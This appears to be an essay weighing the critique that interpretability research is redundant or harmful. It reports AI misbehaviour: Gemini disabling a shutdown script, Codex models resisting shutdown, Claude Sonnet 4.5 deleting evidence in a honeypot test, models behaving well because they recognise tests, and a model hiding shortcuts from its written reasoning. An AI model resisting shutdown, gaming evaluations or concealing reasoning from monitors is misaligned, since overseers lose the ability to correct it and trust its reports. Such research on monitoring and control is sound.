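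In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with an ordinary linear probe at recognising when a user's request had harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott cited the result as a failure for SAEs. The DeepMind researchers had expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, so it may pick up coincidental patterns in its training data. They hoped that a probe limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the concept of harmful intent.

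They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, extra text intended to get a model to comply. Some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The final test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had never seen. The researchers scored each probe by

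*AUROC = P(score of a random harmful request > score of a random harmless one)*,

which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, so it put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit it and did well on new requests from the same sources, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE's copy of the activations had lost some of the relevant information altogether, since an ordinary probe scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests when it read that copy instead of the originals.

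The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE, because the researchers had used it to clean the ordinary probe's training data. While preparing the data, they noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups very well, because only the harmless group contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it, which the ordinary probe would presumably have learned. Smith and colleagues add that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar data flaws without using an SAE, so the SAE may not have been essential for this step.

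This is strong evidence that SAEs were the wrong tool for the job, but much weaker evidence that interpretability is redundant, because the ordinary probe that beat them also reads the model's activations. The test did not include the rival Segerie would have preferred, a language model that reads each request and judges whether it is harmful. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the ordinary probe did and saw many practical uses for such probes as monitors of leading models that need little compute.

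### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did include prompting. It tests how well a method can make a model bring up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the model follows ordinary instructions. The concepts came from labels for existing SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Methods that learn from examples received 144 of them per concept.

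Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

*3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)*.

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, as when a model talks only about the bridge and ignores the question.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting a concept in a text. One of the best detection methods was a simple one that takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the resulting direction. Wu and colleagues also designed a way to learn a direction from labelled examples, and it was the only method working on activations that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning at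 steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the features' labels, which a language model had written, were wrong, so they made their own from posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site whose users tag their posts by topic. If a feature was active on most posts tagged "baseball" and on few others, they labelled it "baseball". They also discarded features with little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, SAEs came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still lost to prompting.

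The improvement depends on a lot of labelled data, whereas the main attraction of an SAE is that it finds features without any. Because the procedure keeps only the best matches, the result also doesn't show how often an SAE will have a usable feature for the concept someone needs. Other results suggest that this varies. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a single SAE feature steered an older model, GPT-2 XL, towards anger better than an existing steering vector did, but results for weddings were mixed. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) blame SAEs' shortcomings on the breadth of the usual training data, and found that an SAE trained only on medical text reconstructed the activations more accurately. That may make SAEs more useful, but only a test on a real task would show whether it does.

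Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. It is still a fair baseline for someone who wants a poem about baseball, because the redundancy charge is that an easier method does the same job, and prompting is easy. The objection has more force when the job is safety. A developer who worries about deception wants to know how a model behaves when it treats its situation as unmonitored, and telling it that nobody is checking may not make it do so. *AxBench* provides little evidence about that case, because nothing in its tasks would lead a model to resist the prompt.

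Even for safety questions, reading a model's reasoning and changing its prompt can sometimes be enough, without examining its internals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to let the shutdown happen. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and formed a simpler hypothesis, that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. They added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, and the model complied every time.

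The team now recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before anything more elaborate. It also no longer believes that methods that examine a model's internals are inherently more rigorous. This is a substantial concession to Segerie from interpretability researchers. However, the explanation for Gemini may not apply to every model. The team notes that Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

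### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic ran into a harder problem in 2025 when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The tests used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, in which an AI can benefit itself by doing something unethical. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques and learns that a scan may soon reveal this. It could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

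Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never did. But in more than 80 per cent of them, Sonnet 4.5's output described the situation as looking like a test. The result therefore fits both a well-behaved model and one that behaves well when it detects a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to separate these possibilities. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent suspicion of a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For one of them, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of a sentence saying that the assistant is an AI undergoing testing, and subtracted from them the activations at the end of a sentence saying that it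 is having a conversation with a user. If *v* is the direction from conversation towards testing, the intervention replaces the activations *h* at every word fragment with

*h − αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. The researchers then ran the tests again.

| Test | Voiced suspicion, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions with suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
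| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model express less suspicion. Some also made it misbehave, and in the scenario with the leaked files it deleted the evidence. As a control, the researchers steered the model equally hard along ten randomly chosen SAE features. It took no misaligned actions, which makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

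The figure of 8 or 9 per cent should still be treated with some caution, because it is the highest of 14 results and the researchers had tuned the steering strength by hand. A direction meant to capture suspicion might also partly represent ethics, so that removing it directly weakens the model's scruples. Anthropic considered this less likely, since neither the prompts nor the features mentioned good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. The model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for models that misbehave without steering, so the intervention may simply have made it think less carefully.

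Google DeepMind's team writes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, but Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the good result. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more under the same steering, so later training seems to have improved the model in other ways too. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far less often than that even with its suspicion suppressed.

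Could a cheaper method have done this? Reading the model's answers was enough to notice the problem, since Sonnet 4.5 usually announced its suspicion. Anthropic also used a technique that needs only a model's output scores, the numbers from which it chooses each next word fragment. It exaggerates whatever has changed between an old model and a new one:

*amplified = new + α (new − old)*.

With *α* = 1, the amplified model voiced suspicion more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it. But the formula cannot remove suspicion without also removing the new model's other improvements, because setting *α* to −1 gives back the old model. The amplified model also became blunter with users, because bluntness had also increased between the two versions.

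The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, which Anthropic also recommended. DeepMind's team doubts that this will be enough in the long run, partly because models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. Anthropic soon faced the problem again with Claude Haiku 4.5, and withheld the full results of one set of behavioural tests. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, the company said the model had recognised the tests so often that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

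This is the best counterexample so far to the charge that interpretability is redundant. A behavioural evaluation had stopped producing clear results, as Hubinger had warned, and changing the model's activations recovered some of the missing information. Nobody has shown that a method without access to the model's internals could have recovered the same information.

The honeypot results give less support to the research that Segerie criticised most. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind points out that the best method in the honeypots was a vector from one pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. SAEs did help the researchers find four of the ten features without having to think of them beforehand, by looking for ones that grew more active on alignment tests during training. One of the four, "Fake or suspicious content", was among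 the two most effective directions when Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations.

Segerie doubted in 2023 whether steering vectors count as interpretability, and DeepMind's team agrees to some extent. The team classes the Sonnet 4.5 work as a use of model internals for control that involves little understanding. The experiment qualifies under the broader definition of interpretability because it helped explain why the score had fallen to zero. A critic can reasonably accept the experiment and still think that mechanistic interpretability is redundant. But the broader claim that other methods do everything interpretability can do, and do it better, is hard to maintain.

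### How written reasoning has held up

Segerie's bet on written reasoning looked good at first. Leading models now routinely reason in text before they answer, though the speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* recalls that it had been far from clear that general-purpose AI agents would develop this way. By July 2025 the idea had support from both sides of the interpretability debate. Hubinger, Greenblatt and Hendrycks all co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called it a "new and fragile opportunity".

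Describing monitoring as fragile is consistent with Hubinger's doubts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes monitoring as most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, where a model probably has to write its steps down. Segerie made the same assumption about takeover plans, but it holds in fewer cases as models learn to do more before they write anything. Monitoring will also miss harms that don't require complex reasoning. The Forum warns that very advanced models may learn to deliberately hide their intentions, and recommends monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

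There is already evidence that a model can have important thoughts it doesn't write down. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tools found signs in the model's activations that it suspected it was being tested, in cases where it had written nothing about this. The tools are sometimes wrong, and suspecting a test is not the same as deceiving anyone. But this is the sort of thought that Hubinger said a model need not write down, and a monitor that read only the text would have missed it.

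Training can also make a model leave thoughts out of its written reasoning. Google described a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, the company penalised shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

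The result closely matches Yudkowsky's warning about optimizing against an interpreted thought. Segerie had used that warning against the proposal to put interpretability tools into the training objective, but it applies just as well to the method he preferred. In both cases, developers can avoid the direct form of the problem by keeping the monitor out of training. Google's case suggests that this takes constant care, since the company trained on the reasoning without meaning to. Segerie had seen that written reasoning would need protection, and proposed technical work and regulation to provide it. Reading a model's reasoning is easy today, but keeping that reasoning informative restricts how developers train every later model.

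Behavioural evaluation has held up less well. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK's AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may behave well for other reasons. But only the remaining 4 per cent of cases show testers how the model acts when the thought doesn't occur to it. In 1,000 tests, that would be about 40 cases, which would probably differ from the rest in other ways too. To learn more, testers can try to build scenarios that the model finds convincing, or suppress its suspicion, though they then can't be sure what else they have changed.

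## Has looking inside models predicted or taught anything new?

Nanda's list also includes theories that interpretability could produce new knowledge. Researchers who understand how models work might predict what later models will do, and people might learn about a subject by studying the internals of a model trained on it. In 2023 Segerie thought the research had achieved neither.

### Explaining after the fact

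Nanda's example of prediction was the induction head and the sudden gain in ability that comes with it. Segerie objected that nobody had needed interpretability to notice the gain. Researchers saw it by measuring the model's loss throughout training and by asking it to copy random sequences of word fragments, which it could do only after a certain point. They used interpretability to find that induction heads appeared at the same time.

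He said the same about grokking, in which a network at first does well only on its training examples, then much later, and often abruptly, starts to solve new ones. Researchers observed this before they looked for the mechanism. Segerie asked readers if they knew of any counterexamples.

He also thought there were easier ways to predict what future systems will look like, such as reading papers from NeurIPS or subscribing to DeepMind's news feed. The image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words correctly, but two months later another one, Imagen, could. Nobody had studied the flaw by looking inside the model to find out whether it would last.

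One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* called this part of the post poor, because "no one is saying" that current tools can predict the future. The commenter took the claim to be about better tools, and argued that if researchers could reverse-engineer GPT-4, they could say how far and how fast such systems would keep improving. That is a fair reading of Nanda's entry, which says only that interpretability may make such predictions possible. But it makes the theory depend on a kind of reverse engineering that has gone slowly, and it offers no way to tell in the meantime whether the plan is working. A modest forecast that came true would be better evidence. When Segerie reviewed his post around the end of 2024, he still knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted future systems.

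### Forecasting a change of character

The best candidate since then is Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. They prompt the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and take

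*v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)*.

Chen and colleagues used these vectors to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered it by fine-tuning models and observing their behaviour, so here too the explanation came after the discovery. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), training on insecure code shifts the model along the "evil" direction because this fits the data more efficiently than learning the narrow habit alone. Adding the direction to a model's activations induces the misbehaviour, and subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour.

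Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how much the model then shows the trait, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports. That alone is not a forecast, because someone has to train the model before measuring the shift. The forecast comes from applying the vector to the training data beforehand. For an example with prompt *x* and answer *y*, researchers let the untrained model write its own answer *y′* and compute

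*v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]*,

where *a* stands for the activations on the prompt and answer together. A high value means that the training answer lies further along the trait than what the model would have said anyway, so training on it should push the model that way. Developers can use the score to flag a suspicious dataset before they train on it.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach independently in *Concept Influence*, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their four datasets covered medical advice, computer code, opinions, and solutions to maths problems, and each was half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples by how strongly each should push the model towards a trait, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. A language model rated the result for the trait from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially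 reduced the trait in every setting. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil score of only about 1, while training on the highest-ranked examples alone produced a score about ten times higher.

Ranking 1,000 examples with the persona score above took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example changes the model's weights. The persona score did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the test situations, as with medical advice and opinions, but was less reliable when the data were remote from the trait, as with the maths mistakes. A simpler version of the score that leaves out *y′* sometimes failed completely on the maths data.

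This pattern is a problem for a forecasting tool, because few developers need a warning that training on vicious opinions will make a model vicious, while many would be surprised that training on wrong arithmetic can. Kowal and colleagues got the best results on all four datasets by combining influence functions with the persona vector, but the combination takes as long as influence functions alone.

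On ordinary training data the effect was useful but small. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5 per cent of examples that the simplest filter ranked safest, the instruction-following score was still 67, and the evil score was 0.8. All four methods they compared need the model's activations or weights. Segerie would ask whether a language model could do as well by reading the conversations and removing the toxic ones.

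The score also doesn't account for the training method. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code moved a model along its misalignment direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A forecast based on the data and the starting model would have been the same for both. In another run, researchers steered a model away from the direction during full fine-tuning, and broad misalignment rose from about 24 to about 51 per cent.

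There is a rival method that uses outputs alone. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona on the kind of prompt they trained on, *p*, with how often they show it on other kinds, *q*. Across models and training settings, the two often follow a line of the form

*Φ⁻¹(q) = a · Φ⁻¹(p) + b*,

where *Φ⁻¹* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If *a* were 1 and *b* were −1, a model that showed the persona on 84 per cent of familiar prompts would show it on about 50 per cent of the others. To use the line, a developer must already have a trained model to test, so the persona vector gives an earlier warning. Outputs can also mislead. *Knowingly Wrong* cites models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain keywords or resembles their training data, and general tests miss these.

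Persona vectors are a counterexample to the claim that interpretability only explains things after the fact. But they predict how an existing model will respond to an existing dataset. Segerie was criticising the more ambitious theory that interpretability could predict the abilities of systems nobody has built yet.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from very early in a model's training can still steer the finished model, so developers might be able to study parts of a model's character long before training ends. The evil vector was an exception in the Apertus model family, where its early versions had almost no effect on the finished model.

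### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Segerie described microscope AI as running a model only halfway, so that people read its activations and never use its output. He doubted that anyone could learn much this way.

A search engine can find a fact that somebody has already written down. Discovering a new one probably takes experiments or active thought, and a system that does those things is an agent rather than a microscope. A fact might also be implicit in the training data, so that a model could absorb it even if nobody had ever stated it. Segerie thought that reading such a fact from the weights would be too hard, like learning category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) by reverse-engineering the mathematician Terence Tao's brain. He also suspected that a model able to make deep discoveries without exploring would already be dangerously capable. He said he was quite uncertain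 about the whole argument.

The step about agents is the easiest to dispute, because a system can explore during training in a sealed environment, and people can then study it without deploying it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate all of it. A system that had to learn medicine by experiment would be harder to keep sealed off.

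Segerie cited AlphaZero as evidence for the skeptical case. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed the network for concepts that the conventional chess program Stockfish already used, and they gained no fundamental new insight into chess. Segerie added that Go players learn from the moves programs make, not from the programs' weights.

Two months after his critique, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They agreed that the earlier study had mostly searched for human ones. For each candidate they looked for a direction *v* in AlphaZero's activations by solving

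*minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to the concept's constraints*.

Roughly, the constraints require *v* to be more active where the concept applies than where it doesn't, and the minimisation keeps *v* simple by setting most of its entries to zero. The positions came from AlphaZero's search through possible continuations, so a concept could describe a plan lasting several moves. The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information absent from human games and they could teach it to another AI program using examples. To check the method, they strengthened directions for known strategic themes and found that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes.

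They then tested four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each player solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. With four puzzles per concept, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
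|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness near the opposing king, which in one line of play made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

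All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52, but the study is small. The later puzzles may have been easier, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's play in positions chosen without the concept vectors. The players may partly have learned to expect the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, which would have helped them on any puzzle graded against its moves.

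They also learned from the program's moves, much as Go players do, but in positions chosen by analysing its internals. In his review, Segerie called the study very cool and quoted Casper's opinion that it was perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date. But he described it as closer to a detailed behavioural analysis guided by the model's internals, and expected general-purpose AI to make such methods obsolete by teaching people directly. If he is right, people will still need some way to check what the AI teaches them, which is easy in chess because a bad plan loses games.

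### What Othello-GPT shows

Another possible discovery is that a small network trained on lists of Othello moves tracks the board. When researchers altered the board in its activations, the network changed its predictions to match, so it was using the board, not just storing it. Segerie asked whether playing Othello well should already have been enough to convince people that such models do more than parrot text. Good play alone doesn't show this, because a network could in principle choose good moves from statistical patterns in its training data without representing the board. One commenter thought such findings were most useful for judging how capable a model is.

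Zach Furman, a commenter who works on the theory of deep learning, called this kind of result the most striking thing to come out of interpretability, because most theories did not predict it. For example, the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of very wide networks, treats the neurons' functions as fixed from the start of training. Almost none of a network's random initial neurons would detect the state of an Othello board, so the theory implies that the trained network should not have such detectors either. Another commenter, interstice, agreed that the theory had failed here but wanted researchers to develop theories first and then use interpretability to find where they fail.

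Furman had first described the network as having learned an algorithmic model of the game. When a reader asked which work showed this, Furman conceded that the phrase was imprecise, since the network might compute the board with something like a huge lookup table. A later comment pointed to research which found that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics" and no clean algorithm. So it is well established that the network represents the board, but not that it computes the board with a neat program. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reverse-engineer larger models into readable code, but nobody could have learned it by watching the network play.

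People interpret even induction heads differently. Segerie joked that with induction heads, researchers were on track to reverse-engineer the model's version of regex, a simple tool for matching patterns in text. A commenter replied that completing a pattern this way resembles *modus ponens*, the rule that lets you conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The commenter added that evidence of reasoning inside models could persuade people who doubt that AI poses a risk. The resemblance to *modus ponens* is loose, because an induction head repeats what came after "Mr" last time whether or not it follows logically.

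### Help for conceptual research

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, defended interpretability on the grounds that seeing how models think would be extremely useful for conceptual work on alignment. This argument did not rely on forecasts or assume that future models would resemble current ones inside, and Gao had little hope of fully understanding a model, of microscope AI, or of finding a "deception neuron". For example, current models are probably not deceptively aligned, but researchers disagree about which feature of current training is responsible, and their answers lead to very different plans. A behavioural experiment can test one of these explanations, but often all the proposed explanations are subtly wrong. Looking inside a model produces much more information, some of which may lead researchers to an explanation that nobody had proposed.

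Segerie fully agreed that past interpretability research had improved his understanding of deep learning. But he replied that funding was short, and the question was how much another hour of interpretability would add compared with an hour of other research. Gao answered that these hours aren't interchangeable, because interpretability gives quick feedback and suits people with a machine-learning background, who may do poor work on vaguer problems that don't excite them. Gao agreed with Segerie that anyone who could do both kinds of work well should choose conceptual research.

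Nanda described two cases that bear on Gao's argument in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. One was Gemini's resistance to being shut down. In one variation of the prompt, his team told the model that they would delete it and replace it with a better one, and asked it to let this happen. The model complied, which is hard to explain if it was trying to preserve itself. Nanda admitted it was slightly embarrassing that ordinary prompts had solved the puzzle, rather than more elaborate techniques.

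The other case concerned how models store facts. Researchers in David Bau's group had edited a language model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Nanda compares a model's early layers to a database, and says the edit may have left the entry for Paris in place and overridden it with a much stronger one for Rome, although the edit seemed to replace the old fact. The edited model would also answer "Rome" if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

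The distinction matters for safety because developers may want a model to forget how to make biological weapons before they release its weights. If they have only suppressed the knowledge, anyone with the weights can recover it fairly easily. Gao had this kind of conceptual gain in mind, although here too it took an ordinary question to expose the fault.

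## Does interpretability do harm?

Gao and Segerie agreed that interpretability had improved people's understanding of deep learning. That understanding can also help people build stronger models, which is the main reason Segerie thought the research might do more harm than good. He also worried that it gives people false confidence, that it makes AI companies look more responsible than they are, and that models will learn to evade it if developers use it in training. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four harms than for others.

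### From induction heads to new architectures

Segerie's main example of capabilities spillover, the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful, is the induction head. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each word fragment with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary *x* through the text. At each step *i* the model reads an input *uᵢ*, updates the summary and produces an output *yᵢ*:

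*xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ* and *yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ*,

where training sets the numbers in *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. For a text of *N* fragments, the work grows only about as fast as *N* log *N*. In 2022, however, these models were clearly worse at language than models with attention.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. In the first, which came from Anthropic's research on induction heads, a special marker appears twice in a string of symbols, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2" and "c 4" and must give the right number when a letter comes up again. Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare symbols far apart, and designed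 a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the most recent symbols, another stores a value for the rest of the text, and multiplying their signals lets the layer store a value only when the right letter came before it.

They then tested the layer on ordinary web text using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
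|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (existing state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (existing) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that a later design, which also drew on the induction-head research, matched the quality of a GPT-style model with 20 per cent less computation. The larger models in that comparison had 355 million parameters, about 1/500 the size of GPT-3.

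So there was a spillover, but it is less clear how much interpretability contributed. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to separate work, and that task alone would have exposed a weakness in the older models. The marker task is a behavioural test, so by Segerie's argument about induction heads, engineers didn't need interpretability to notice that state space models can't copy patterns. The last two rows of the table also suggest a small effect. Adding two attention layers to an existing state space model brought it within 0.2 points of the equivalent H3 model.

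In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3 and Hyena, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Some developers have since released large models that mix state space layers with attention, so this line of work has lasted better than his comment suggested. Chan also warned against taking much comfort from the record. If such advances rarely last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

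Segerie's other example is the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies the activations from its final layer by a table of weights *W*, which gives a score for every possible next fragment. The logit lens applies that step to the activations *h* of an earlier layer *ℓ*:

*scores at layer ℓ = W h(ℓ)*.

Researchers use the logit lens to watch a model's prediction take shape. Engineers can use it to save time, because if the prediction is already settled halfway through the network, the model can skip the remaining layers. Segerie complained that the concrete application had been faster models, not oversight of deceptive ones. But he noted that the paper he had in mind doesn't cite the logit lens and only relies on a very similar method. The engineers may well have thought of skipping layers without any help from interpretability.

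*The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and Mckernon, 2023) offers a different example, DeepMind's Chinchilla, where a pattern in how models improve with size and computing power led directly to a stronger model. This is an even weaker case, because researchers find such patterns by training many models and measuring their loss, without looking inside them.

### Is capability easier to improve than safety?

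H3 illustrates Segerie's argument that capability is easier to improve because it is easier to measure. Fu and colleagues could tell from a single number whether their layer was an improvement, but safety teams have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to deceive people.

Another commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* argued that an advance useful for both alignment and capabilities would mostly serve capabilities, since more people work on them and alignment is harder. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models more capable adds little if many already exist, while alignment has hardly any workable methods and could gain a great deal from one. H3 fits the reply fairly well, since it is one of many attempts to make language models cheaper.

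The longest list of spillovers comes from a defender of the field, Potts (2025), whose *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers people who say that interpretability never improves anything. He cites the induction-head architectures, a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that helped produce a record-breaking one, and better image models that followed from a discovery about their internal "register tokens". He also credits interpretability, in a broad sense, with better ways of representing word order, which helped make very long inputs possible.

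These examples support the charge of spillover better than Segerie's own, but Potts counts as interpretability any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis by the people building them. Developers would keep doing this analysis whatever safety researchers decided. In August 2025, Potts could not point to a comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, developers fixed it without examining any circuit. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year came closer to the kind of success he was looking for.

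Potts advised the field to make more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from AI safety. Nanda had feared something like this in 2023, when he wrote that he would be sad to see a field where making models better was the high-status work. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, a company that promotes the opposite view, that improving models and making them safe go together. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* sets the goal of replacing powerful but unreliable AI with "intentionally designed systems". Goodfire's tools would help developers find a problem in a model and trace it to its cause.

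Some recent results serve both aims. Anthropic traced Claude's tendency to answer English questions in Russian to faulty training examples, and so learned how to remove a fault that also made the product worse. Filtering training data with persona vectors also serves both aims. Whether this is spillover depends on whether the improvement would have reached customers later without interpretability. A company has plenty of other ways to find out that its chatbot is answering in the wrong language.

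Commenters on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a post from October 2024, disagreed about how much interpretability has advanced capabilities overall. One doubted that anyone had yet used it to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. Another offered to bet otherwise, arguing that Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook does. The first asked for an example of interpretability research that had changed engineers' intuitions in this way. Such influence could be large without showing up in citations, so neither commenter could settle the question.

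### The argument about publishing

Even a small spillover might be avoidable if researchers kept their results private. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, April 2023) gives arguments for and against publishing. Publication brings in researchers, exposes mistakes and helps people who have no connections in the field. But most machine-learning researchers who read the work will care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take back an idea once it is online.

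Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had made it more capable. But they had confirmed with the researchers involved that the induction-head research was a core motivation for two capabilities papers. They expected a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm, so five harmless publications would not show that the sixth was safe. They recommended sending the riskiest work only to trusted colleagues at first and publishing the rest widely. They thought a new circuit for a familiar task carried very little risk, while a basic discovery about how networks store information might carry a lot.

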